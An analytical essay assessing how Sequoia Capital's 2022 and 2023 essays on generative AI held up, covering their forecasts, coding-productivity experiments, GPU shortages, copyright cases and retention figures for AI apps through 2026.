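# Sequoia Capital's "Generative AI's Act Two": its 2023 self-assessment and how its judgments aged

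## What Sequoia predicted in 2022 and why it looked back a year later

In September 2023, the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *Generative AI's Act Two*, an essay on the market for generative AI, which is software that produces text, computer code, images, speech or video on request. Sequoia partners Sonya Huang and Pat Grady wrote it and credited OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as third author. A year earlier, they had forecast how the market would develop in Sequoia's *Generative AI: A Creative New World* (2022), with the older model GPT-3 as co-author. In the second essay, they graded that forecast, warned that people were trying AI apps but not continuing to use them, and argued that a different kind of product would come next.

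A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies, most of which disappoint, and depends on the few that grow very large. Sequoia's investments include Apple, Google, YouTube, WhatsApp and Instagram. *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (The Decoder, 2022) repeated an estimate that companies backed by Sequoia make up around 20% of the Nasdaq. Grady, one of the two forecasters, has since become co-leader of the firm with Alfred Lin and now helps decide where it invests (The Information, *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*).

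Both essays end by inviting founders of AI companies to email the partners. In the first, Huang and Grady also mentioned that Sequoia had already invested in the field. Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022), a newsletter from the same month, read the first essay as a plain request for people to start AI companies. Sequoia gains when talented people start such companies and bring them to the firm first, so the optimism in both essays should be discounted somewhat. The admissions in the second essay deserve more weight because they go against the firm's interest. Even these could warrant a little suspicion, since an investor who is still buying shares does not mind if the market cools.

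The first essay probably appeared on 19 September 2022, the date given in both Upcarta's *Generative AI* (2022), an entry in an online reading list, and a blog post called *Generative AI* (2023). Workweek, writing on 30 September, said it came out "earlier this week", which would mean the 26th or later. The phrase "one year ago" in the second essay, Huang and Grady's *Generative AI's Act Two* (2023), fits publication in September 2023, and the essay was out by 7 October, when the site SwissCognitive reposted it.

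### Four waves, ending in killer apps

The 2022 argument starts from a contrast. Computers had long been good at analysis, such as spotting fraud or predicting when a delivery would arrive. What had changed, Huang and Grady wrote, was that they were starting to make things. They explained the timing with a history in four waves:

- Before 2015, researchers worked with small models. These handled analytical tasks well but could not write or program at a human level.
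- From 2015, the models grew. Google researchers introduced the transformer, a design that trains faster and produces better language models, and the computing power that went into training rose a millionfold between 2015 and 2020. GPT-3 made a strong impression, but models of this size were expensive, hard to run and mostly closed to outsiders.
- From 2022, costs fell, partly through new techniques such as diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. Developers gained access to the models, in some cases for free.
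- "Now", meaning September 2022, came the killer apps: products so useful that people take up a new technology in order to have them.

The first two waves had already happened, the third was months old, and the fourth was a forecast worded in the present tense. Huang and Grady supported the forecast with an analogy to the smartphone, whose camera, GPS and constant connection had made new kinds of apps possible, a handful of which became enormous. The analogy is a decent reason to expect killer apps of some sort, but it gives little help in predicting whether startups or the makers of the models would own them, which is what an investor most needs to know.

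They also pointed to the pace of growth, and suggested that a "Large Model Moore's Law" might hold, named after the rule of thumb that chips improve at a steady exponential rate. The millionfold figure looks high. Alongside its report, The Decoder printed an estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and that a separate line of very large models, starting in late 2015, needed 10 to 100 times more. Ten doublings in five years make a factor of about 1,000, and a jump to the line of large models raises it to between 10,000 and 100,000. The result depends heavily on which models one compares. The forecast did not depend on the millionfold figure, because growth was extraordinary even by the lower estimates.

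### The 10% claim

Huang and Grady argued that AI could make the billions of people in knowledge and creative work at least 10% more efficient or more creative, and could therefore generate trillions of dollars of value. They gave no calculation, but a simple one produces a figure of that size. If a worker produces $10,000 worth of output a year, a 10% gain is worth $1,000, which adds up to $1 trillion for every billion workers.

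So the total does not depend on very optimistic assumptions about the technology, but it does depend on nearly everyone in those jobs adopting the tools and continuing to use them. The essay gives no date by which this should happen and no way to measure it. The trillions also might not go to the companies selling the software, because customers could keep most of the gain through lower prices. Huang and Grady, however, expected stock market value to rise in step with the gain.

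In Marketing AI Institute's *Sequoia Capital Goes All-In on Generative AI*, the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, called the 10% estimate conservative and thought a three- to fivefold gain in productivity was well within reason. The article also reported that Sequoia thought the cost of producing one more piece of creative or knowledge work would fall towards zero, though Huang and Grady had described this only as "the dream".

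### Big brain, little brain and the data flywheel

The 2022 essay's description of how an AI company is built had the most direct bearing on who would make money. Many products can run on one large general-purpose model, such as GPT-3. Huang and Grady called this model the "big brain", and people now call it a foundation model. The companies that sell finished products built on foundation models make up the application layer. In the essay, an app was a user interface plus a "little brain" of its own. As the app gathered data from its users, the company could fine-tune its model, or train it further on that data, which would make it better at its particular job, smaller, and cheaper to run.

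This was meant to solve an obvious problem. If every startup can rent the same big brain, any of them can copy any other, and none has a moat, an advantage that keeps competitors from taking its customers. Sequoia's answer in 2022 was the data flywheel, a loop with three steps:

1. An app attracts users who use it a great deal.
2. The company turns that use into a better model. It can improve the prompts (the instructions the app sends to the model), fine-tune on the accumulated data, and treat users' choices as training labels. When someone keeps one of four suggested logos, for instance, the company learns which one was good.
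3. The better model brings in more users, who use the app more, and the loop starts again.

A rival that arrived later with the same foundation model but no users would then have a worse product. Huang and Grady expected the winners to pick one field, such as code, design or games. Because a company needs users to improve its model and a good model to attract users, they suggested starting with a plugin for software people already had, such as Photoshop or a code editor. The company could gain users and collect data there, and later try to replace the host program with one designed around AI from the start.

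The data flywheel argument rests on two premises that the partners did not examine at the time. The first is that users keep coming back, since otherwise the startup has no data to learn from. The second is that what the startup's model has learned stays valuable when a new foundation model comes out. If the new model can do, without that training, what a startup spent a year of user data teaching the old one, the startup loses its head start. By 2023 both premises looked doubtful, and Huang and Grady put the data flywheel on their list of mistakes.

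Sequoia recognized in 2022 that the products then on sale were weak. It compared the first generative apps with the first iPhone apps, which were "somewhat gimmicky and thin", with no clear business model and little to tell one from another. It also listed copyright, safety and cost as unsolved problems. It had already outlined the complaint it would make about "Act One" in 2023.

### The forecast chart

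Huang and Grady charted what AI models might be able to do with text, code, images and video or 3D at dates up to 2030. They called everything from 2025 on "just a guess". In The Decoder's summary of the chart, AI for code, language and images would largely replace human labor or comprehensively complement it by 2030. That description would fit a world in which most programmers have lost their jobs, but also one in which all of them have kept their jobs and work with an assistant.

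The text around the chart is more specific about where each kind of output stood and what would come next:

| Output | State in September 2022 | Expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Decent short and medium-length pieces, mostly first drafts | Higher quality, longer pieces, models tuned to particular trades |
| Code | GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, writing nearly 40% of the code in projects that had it | A large near-term effect on developers' productivity; programming by people who are not developers |
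| Images | Recent but already viral; detailed renderings from rough sketches | Design tools that go from a text description to a manufactured object |
| Video and 3D | Further behind | First foundational models in one to two years |

Most of the predictions in the table follow the same pattern. In 2022, people treated AI output as a draft and finished it themselves. Huang and Grady expected the drafts to improve, partly thanks to user data, until people could use them as the final product. They expected some things to take much longer. Fully usable game scenes generated from a written description were "probably a long way off", and a Pixar-style film generated from text appeared in a daydream about life several decades later. Others in the field expected faster progress. The Decoder reported that David Holz, who runs the image-generation company Midjourney, thought at the time that AI might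 produce images at 30 frames per second within two years and that game consoles might generate whole worlds within ten.

The last row of the table comes from an early copy of the English original, which the Chinese site Huxiu published beneath its translation on 28 September 2022 (Huang and Grady, 2022, *AI创作,一门万亿美元的大生意?*). In that copy, video and 3D models are "further behind" and one to two years away. On Sequoia's own site, they are now "coming up the curve quickly", and research groups are releasing them "as we speak". Sequoia evidently rewrote the passage after publication. The change is small, but it makes the forecast about video look slightly better than it was.

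Their timing errors were mostly in that direction, as they expected less progress than occurred and expected it later. They conceded this in 2023, and in a later essay, Sequoia Capital's *2026*, they told founders that their "dreams for 2030" had become possible for 2026. They even declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived, with coding agents (AI systems that program on their own) as the first example. That declaration is a recruiting slogan as well as an assessment, but the essay still brings the horizon of the 2022 chart forward by four years.

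### From ChatGPT to the summer of discontent

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about ten weeks after the first essay. Huang and Grady wrote that it set off a burst of company-building over the following year, which they compared with the early days of the internet. They described programmers filling shared houses in San Francisco at weekends to build autonomous agents and companion chatbots, and researchers who had worked in obscurity taking charge of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

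Then, as they told it, excitement turned into near-hysteria. Every company seemed to be offering an "AI copilot", an assistant that works alongside a person inside a piece of software. Founders sent Sequoia similar pitches for an AI version of Salesforce, Adobe or Instagram. Investors were again putting $100 million into seed rounds, normally a startup's first and smallest funding round, for companies that had no product yet. Companies competed for staff and for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Huang and Grady called this an unsustainable feeding frenzy that "we found ourselves in", and the "we" is fair because firms like Sequoia took part in it.

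The flood of lookalikes is roughly what one would expect from the 2022 picture without the flywheel. Anyone could rent the "big brain", the large general-purpose model, but the "little brain" an app added on top needed users and time to develop. Hardly any of these companies had either, so most were left with a thin interface that another team could build in a few weeks.

By the summer of 2023, the mood around generative AI had worsened. Artists, writers and singers were challenging the use of their work, and policymakers in Washington were debating regulation and superintelligence. Huang and Grady were most worried by a rumor in Silicon Valley that generative AI was not useful. They acknowledged that products were falling well short of expectations, demand for many applications had begun to level off, and users were not staying. Many AI companies, they wrote, had neither a lasting advantage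 over competitors nor "product-market fit", the investor's term for a product that a sizable group of customers wants.

"Generative AI's Act Two" responds to doubts about the technology's usefulness mainly by pointing to revenue. Generative AI startups already had more than $1 billion of it, a level that software-as-a-service (software rented online by subscription) took years to reach. This shows that people were willing to pay, but not that the products were useful, because customers who subscribe out of curiosity also produce revenue for a while. The article also cites an economist's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine. That example proves only that skeptics can be wrong, and plenty of technologies have disappointed after a promising first year.

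Huang and Grady argued that developers in the first year, which they called "Act One", had discovered a new tool and built light demonstrations of it instead of starting from a customer's problem. In their view, the disappointment reflected badly on the early products but didn't weaken the technology's prospects. They cited Amara's law, which says that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, though this could excuse almost any bad year. They also sorted the 2022 essay's predictions into hits and misses, which an outsider can check.

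## How the 2023 essay graded its own predictions

Huang and Grady listed five things they had got wrong and five they had got right. The last column below shows what they wrote about each point in their 2022 essay, *Generative AI*.

| Grade | Item | Their reasoning in 2023 | In the 2022 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Speed of progress | Good code, video and speech arrived years early | A chart with dates up to 2030 |
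| Wrong | Supply of chips | Growing companies lacked GPUs, not customers | Nothing on shortages; computing was getting cheaper |
| Wrong | Vertical separation (some companies make the models, others sell the products) | The most successful apps came from companies that did both | Taken for granted: many apps would run on one "big brain" |
| Wrong | Competition | Google and Adobe reacted fast, and many niches were crowded | Startups would later try to replace established software; nothing on how its owners would react |
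| Wrong | Data moats | The next foundation models might wipe out what startups had learned from users | The data flywheel would give the best companies a lasting advantage |
| Right | The category took off | Developers, corporate buyers and investors all arrived | The start of a "platform shift" |
| Right | First killer apps | ChatGPT, Character, GitHub Copilot, Midjourney | "We expect killer apps to emerge" |
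| Right | Developers are the key | Founders pitched uses nobody had imagined | Wider access to models would make applications bloom |
| Right | Changing form of products | First drafts were giving way to editing tools and agents | Drafts would improve and editing would become iterative; nothing on agents |
| Right | Copyright, ethics and "existential dread" | Loud disputes and unclear rules | One sentence calling copyright, safety and costs unresolved |

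Six of these items go back to claims in the first essay that could have turned out false: the speed of progress, the split between model makers and app companies, the data flywheel, the growth of the category, the killer apps and the move beyond first drafts. The GPU shortage and the fast reaction of large companies were surprises, since the first essay had taken no position on either. It was still fair to count them as errors, because a market forecast that omits what will limit growth is missing something important.

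Huang and Grady graded their successes more generously. In 2022 they had noted that copyright was unresolved without predicting how it would be settled, yet a year later they took credit because people were arguing about it. They also took credit for "existential dread", which had no counterpart in the first essay. The item on developers is nearly as weak, because it relies on founders' pitches for music communities, AI matchmakers and customer support agents, which mostly show that the founders wanted funding.

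Huang and Grady were plainly right that the category took off, but part of their case is circular because they cited the venture capital flowing in, some of which was Sequoia's.

Two of the admissions are also rather comfortable, because technology that arrives faster than expected and demand that exceeds the chip supply are good news for anyone who owns shares in AI companies. The admissions about vertical separation, competition and data moats are less comfortable, because each bears on whether a startup can keep its profits. Even there, Huang and Grady wrote that separation "hasn't happened yet" and that they still expected it, but they set no deadline, so the prediction can't be proved wrong.

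### Was it really "nearly a decade"?

Huang and Grady claimed in 2023 that they had expected to wait "nearly a decade" for intern-level code, Hollywood-quality video and speech that did not sound mechanical. For code, this doesn't match their own chart, in which AI would turn a text description into a draft product around 2025 and into a finished one, better than a full-time developer's work, around 2030. An intern is much less skilled than a full-time developer, so intern-level code belongs near the 2025 column, about three years after the forecast.

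The claim fits video better, since the chart had films and games becoming "personalized dreams" around 2030, about eight years out. The 2022 essay's text gave no date for speech. It described consumer and business uses as "just getting good" and film and podcasts as setting a high bar.

So the confession overstates how cautious Sequoia had been about code, which makes the year's progress look more dramatic than it was. As evidence that the future had arrived, the essay cites ElevenLabs' synthetic voices on TikTok and a film festival run by the video company Runway. The voices are decent evidence, but a festival of AI films is some way from Hollywood quality, and the essay offers no evidence for code.

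By late 2026 the point about code is no longer in doubt. The AI company Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Anthropic also reported in the filing that the daily code contribution per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average.

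The second number is weak evidence of productivity. The Decoder called the real productivity gain unclear when it reported earlier Anthropic data, in which engineers shipped eight times as much code in the second quarter. If the two figures share a baseline, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it is hard to believe that useful output grew that fast. But the 90% figure is enough to show that AI can do an intern's programming.

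Many others also underestimated how soon AI would improve. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Huang and Grady were too cautious even though they had a financial stake in AI, which gave them a reason to talk it up.

### What nobody can score

Outsiders can properly score a forecast when it includes a probability, a deadline and a test for success. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Suppose Huang and Grady had given a 90% chance that some generative AI app would reach 100 million monthly users by September 2023. Because ChatGPT did so, their score would have been (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, where 0 is perfect. A 60% forecast would have scored 0.16. "We expect" gives no probability to put into the formula, so readers can't tell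 whether a correct forecast reflected confidence or luck.

A hit rate of five out of ten means very little, because the forecasters picked the ten items after seeing the results and left out some obvious ones. "Generative AI's Act Two" doesn't grade the claim that AI would make knowledge workers at least 10% more efficient, or the "exceptional user engagement" on which the data flywheel depended.

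For comparison, the research group Epoch AI checked forecasts of how AI would score on particular tests in 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. Because these forecasts were numerical, readers can measure the size and direction of each miss, which they can't do with entries such as "draft" and "final" in the 2022 chart.

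### The evidence for killer apps

The prediction of killer apps was the most important success Huang and Grady claimed, and they supported it with one figure for each of four products.

"Generative AI's Act Two" reported that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in six weeks without paid promotion, compared with two and a half years for Instagram and four for Facebook. The best-known source for the 100 million figure is an estimate by the bank UBS, based on web traffic data and reported by Reuters in February 2023. The estimate was for January, so "two months" would be safer than "six weeks". Either is impressive, but the figure measures how many people tried a free website, and Facebook grew when far fewer people were online.

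**Character** lets people chat with invented personalities. Huang and Grady wrote both that users spend an average of two hours in the app and that the average session lasts two hours, and they named no source for either figure. These are different measures, since a person may open the app several times a day. A few very heavy users can also raise an average like this. Still, it suggests that some people were deeply attached to the product, which was true of few AI apps in 2023.

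**Midjourney**, an image generator, had reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue with a team of eleven. This is the best commercial evidence of the four, because customers were paying. It also shows that the success was narrow. Huang and Grady put the combined revenue of all generative AI startups at over $1 billion. If the total was not far above that, Midjourney alone brought in perhaps a fifth of it or more.

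**GitHub Copilot.** The coding assistant made developers "55% more efficient", in their words.

Two of the four, Copilot and Midjourney, were hardly new. The 2022 essay had already praised Copilot, and Huang and Grady had illustrated it with Midjourney, so these products do little to confirm the forecast that killer apps were about to appear. ChatGPT was big enough to confirm the forecast by itself.

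### Where Copilot's 55% came from

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment behind the figure. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The experiment ran in May and June 2022, before Sequoia published its first essay.

They hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web as usual. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a request as text and returned the right response, without handling real network traffic. Participants started from skeleton code and could see the twelve automatic tests their code had to pass. They earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

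Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The estimate is imprecise because the groups were small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. Less experienced programmers appeared to gain more. Participants guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, well under the measured effect.

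"55% more efficient" understates the experiment's result, since a person who needs 55.8% less time does about 2.3 times as much work per hour. But it is far too strong a claim about software development in general. Most programmers work on large existing systems with colleagues who review their changes, and Peng and colleagues acknowledged that their task included none of this. They also didn't examine the quality of the code.

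### What later experiments found

More realistic settings produced smaller gains. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomized trial with 96 engineers at Google, those with AI were about 21% faster. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, summarized in *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes this as roughly half of GitHub's number, but GitHub measured time per task. Cutting that time by 55.8% would raise tasks per hour by about 126%, so 26% is closer to a fifth of the original effect.

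*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial with the opposite result. The researchers, working for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models from early 2025.

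With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues also criticized the Copilot experiment for using a toy web server, because models' training data probably included many similar programs. They did not conclude that AI was useless to programmers in general. An assistant is least useful to experts working in code they know very well.

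The follow-up trial is more relevant to 2026, but it partly failed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals for the change in time include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%), so neither result rules out no effect.

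The researchers don't trust these estimates, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than measured because the study missed the most enthusiastic users and the tasks best suited to AI.

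That reluctance is some evidence that people value the tools, but it is weaker because the developers in the first trial also felt faster while working more slowly. The same doubt applies to a survey by METR (2026), in which technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work.

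Studies of ordinary work avoid the refusal problem but give up random assignment. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where its authors work. Engineers who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to the code) than they otherwise would have. The paper notes that a merged change may be large or trivial.

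Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. Agents made code review the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in requests for changes. This complicates Sequoia's argument, because customers pay for working software, and faster programming doesn't automatically produce more of it.

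### Chips, incumbents and courts since 2023

The GPU shortage eased soon after Huang and Grady admitted they had not predicted it. Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* placed the peak of the shortage in late 2023. Not everyone agreed that it was over. Clark reported in *Sequoia, Andreessen at Odds Over Chip Shortage* that the rival firm Andreessen Horowitz was stockpiling GPUs to rent to startups, while Sequoia thought extra production would waste investors' money.

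Supply kept limiting the industry, but the shortages changed. In autumn 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was now short of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than chips. Memory chips then ran short too, as AI data centers took so much of the supply that phone and computer makers had to pay more for what was left. Huang and Grady were wrong about which bottleneck would last, but right that demand would run into physical limits.

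Sequoia's worry about incumbents has held up best in the case of Google. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first public demonstration in February 2023. Google renamed Bard and Duet as Gemini a year later, and its Gemini models are now among the strongest available to the public. Adobe kept developing its own Firefly image models, but from 2025 it also offered models from Google and OpenAI inside the Firefly app. It could do this because designers already worked in its software, whereas a startup selling "AI Adobe" would have had to win them over first.

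On copyright, Huang and Grady wrote that no startup wanted to be the Napster to somebody else's Spotify, meaning the illegal pioneer that clears the way for a licensed successor. They also wrote that Japan had declared that content used to train AI "has no IP rights". This overstates Japanese law, which lets developers copy works for data analysis unless that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

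American courts began to rule on AI training and copyright in 2025, and their rulings differed. In February, a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. In June, Judge William Alsup in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge sided with Meta in a similar case, largely because the authors presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The Napster comparison proved apt in music, where Universal Music sued the song generator Udio in 2024, settled in October 2025 and agreed to build a licensed service with it.

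## The warning about retention and daily use, and the figures since

Huang and Grady conceded in "Generative AI's Act Two", right after claiming credit for the first killer apps, that most people who tried AI apps did not make a habit of them. They relied on two measures. Month-1 retention is the share of an app's new users who still use it one month later. DAU/MAU is an app's average daily active users divided by its monthly active users, which shows how often users return.

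DAU/MAU is the share of days in a month on which an app's average user opens it. Huang and Grady reported a median of 14% for generative AI apps, which is what an app would score if every user opened it about once a week. WhatsApp's 85% means that its average user opens it on about 25 days out of 30. Very different patterns of use can produce the same ratio. An app would also score 14% if 11% of its users came every day and the rest came once a month, and a company could build a decent business on those daily users.

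### What the 2023 charts compared

Huang and Grady charted both measures for mobile apps. Voicebot's *Generative AI Apps Struggle With Retention and Engagement*, a news report on the essay, gives these values:

| | Generative AI apps | Established consumer apps |
|---|---|---|
| Month-1 retention, median | 42% | 63% |
| Month-1 retention, examples | ChatGPT 56% | YouTube 85%, Candy Crush 48% |
| DAU/MAU, median | 14% | 51% |
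| DAU/MAU, examples | Character 41%, ChatGPT 14% | WhatsApp 85%, YouTube 64% |

The AI apps had two-thirds of the established apps' retention but little more than a quarter of their daily use. ChatGPT kept more of its new users than Candy Crush. Huang and Grady asked whether people stick around and answered "Not really", but the charts better support a milder criticism, that many people kept using the apps only occasionally.

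The comparison was also harsh, because it set AI apps such as the photo editors Lensa and Remini against YouTube, WhatsApp and Candy Crush, which are among the most successful apps ever made. Other apps released in the previous year or two would have made a fairer benchmark. The essay's text doesn't explain who collected the data, how the partners chose the apps, or what "retention" means. Voicebot took it to mean that the app was still on the phone, which is a weaker test than whether someone still used it.

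### Does rare use mean little value?

Huang and Grady inferred from the low daily use that people were not getting enough value from AI products, and they called proving value the industry's biggest problem. The inference is shaky, because plenty of useful tools aren't needed every day. Someone may need tax software for one week a year and happily pay for it. WhatsApp is an odd standard for such a tool, since people have a reason to open it every time a friend messages them.

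The charts also left out most places where people used AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT's iPhone app in May 2023 and its Android app in July, so many regular users still used it in a browser. A person who used ChatGPT all day on a laptop but opened the phone app only on Sundays would have counted as a weekly user. People used GitHub Copilot in a code editor and Midjourney in the chat program Discord, so phone data could hardly capture two of the four killer apps that Huang and Grady had just praised.

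Anthropic later became the clearest counterexample. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) put its assistant Claude at less than 0.5% of the mobile AI assistant market in December 2025. Yet Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Claude's share of the mobile market reflected almost none of that business.

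In March 2024, six months after the essay, Huang repeated the warning with better evidence for the value problem. She was speaking at AI Ascent, Sequoia's conference for founders, and Sequoia Capital's *The AI opportunity* (2024) records her remarks. AI apps still fell far short of other mobile apps on retention and daily use, and most people only tinkered with AI once a week or once a month. When Sequoia interviewed users, one of the main reasons they gave for leaving was that the model couldn't reliably do what they had seen in an impressive demonstration. This explanation can be tested, because if weak models drove people away, better models should bring them back. Huang predicted that they would.

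### ChatGPT's users come back more often

By May 2025, Huang said that ChatGPT's ratio of daily to monthly active users (DAU/MAU) had risen from roughly 14% to about Reddit's level and was approaching Google's, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Sonya Huang on AI application layer winners* (2025), a summary of an interview. The summary gives no percentage for ChatGPT's new level, Reddit's or Google's. Huang had also talked about improved retention across generative AI apps at that year's conference, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025), again without a figure.

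In December, Andreessen Horowitz's (a16z) *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) cited estimates by the data firm Yipit that put ChatGPT's DAU/MAU at 36% and that of Google's Gemini at 21%. At 36%, the average user uses ChatGPT on about eleven days in 30, compared with about four in the 2023 chart. That is a large improvement, but 36% is still below both the 51% median for established apps and Character's 41% in 2023.

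Some of the increase may come from a change of method, since the 2023 figure covered phones only and Moore and Moore don't specify which devices the 36% covers. But retention also rose in estimates that used one method throughout. Yipit's estimates, published by the investment firm BOND (2025), put the rise in weekly retention among ChatGPT's desktop users at about 23 percentage points between January 2023 and April 2025. Yipit tracks several million people through sources such as browser extensions and VPNs. These people may not be typical, but there is little reason to think that would produce a false upward trend.

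Longer-term retention looked good too. Half of ChatGPT's desktop users were still using it in the twelfth month, twice Gemini's share. The gap was smaller among paying users, where ChatGPT kept 68% and Gemini kept 57%.

Public reports in 2026 used other measures. Sensor Tower (2026), another firm that estimates app use, reported that ChatGPT's mobile app reached one billion monthly users in May. Its analyst Yuwen Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, put monthly use per user at about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. ChatGPT's figure is about seven minutes a day, which is respectable for a tool but small compared with entertainment. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Claude's retention rate was approaching ChatGPT's, which implies that ChatGPT's was still higher.

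The figure of a billion monthly users doesn't show how often they return, and there is some reason to doubt that the 36% has held. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated in March that ChatGPT's app had lost daily users worldwide for three months in a row. If its monthly users kept growing over those months, its DAU/MAU fell.

### Whether the other apps improved

The 2023 warning was about the median for AI apps, and one leading app's progress doesn't change that median. None of the later figures covers a broad sample of apps, so they don't show whether retention and daily use improved across the category.

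The user counts that Moore and Moore took from Sensor Tower for mid-December 2025 give two more ratios of daily to monthly users. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 9.5 million daily and 38 million monthly users, a ratio of 25%. Meta AI had 4.2 million and 26.6 million, or 16%. So all four big assistants with available figures were above the old 14% median, though Meta AI was only just above it. But these assistants come from some of the best-funded companies in the world, so their ratios are weak evidence of how often people would use a startup's photo editor or writing app.

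OpenAI's own video app suggests that novelty still wears off quickly. People downloaded Sora more than 12 million times, but Sensor Tower estimated that under 8% of users were active at day 30, while top consumer apps keep over 30%. The 8% is not comparable with the 42% median from 2023, because day-30 retention usually counts only people who open the app on that day, while monthly measures tend to count anyone who returns during the month. This difference would explain why established apps scored 63% in Sequoia's chart but top apps score only somewhat above 30% on the day-30 measure.

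Use is also concentrated in a few apps. Sensor Tower projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. But ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter. An average over all users could therefore rise a lot even if most developers' apps were used no more than before.

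These figures don't capture growth in the use of AI inside existing products. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that Google has built AI into Search and Meta has built it into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. People may use AI in these products every day without ever opening an AI app.

In the 2025 interview in which Huang praised ChatGPT, she also said that a meaningful number of startups were raising money on "vibe revenue", by which she meant trial projects counted as revenue and poor retention presented as growth.

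### Curious visitors

In Andreessen Horowitz's *Retention Is All You Need*, Rodriguez and Immerman (2025) gave a more favorable explanation for the early loss of customers. They argued that AI products attract "tourists", who pay $20 to try something for a month and never meant to stay, and that their departure makes a product look worse than it is. They found that revenue from a typical group of new customers levels off around the third month, and proposed measuring retention by dividing the group's revenue in month 12 by its revenue in month 3.

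Suppose a group of customers pays $100 in its first month, $40 in month 3 and $38 in month 12. Retention after a year is 38% by the usual calculation and 95% (38/40) by the new one, which starts from month 3. The new figure can exceed 100% if the remaining customers spend more over time. Rodriguez and Immerman also described a rarer "smiling" curve, in which people who had left come back as the product improves, and named ChatGPT as the best example.

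The tourist theory is plausible, and it fits the 2023 charts, which date from the height of public curiosity about AI apps. But the new ratio is a weak reply to Sequoia's warning because it excludes the people who left early, whose departure was the problem. An app that loses 97% of its customers in three months and keeps the other 3% forever would score 100%. Rodriguez and Immerman partly allow for this by telling founders to track the acquisition cost per customer still present in month 3. Their data also comes from dozens of top-performing companies and is measured in dollars, so it can't show how well the median app keeps its users.

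### Users who switch models

Other data suggests that some of the people who leave are not casual users. Aubakirova (2025), in *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect*, examined developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of AI models. Of those who began using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, when it was new, almost 35% were still using it five months later. Of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, about 40% were still using it after four months. Developers who arrived in the autumn left much faster, and two less distinctive models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, never gained a loyal group.

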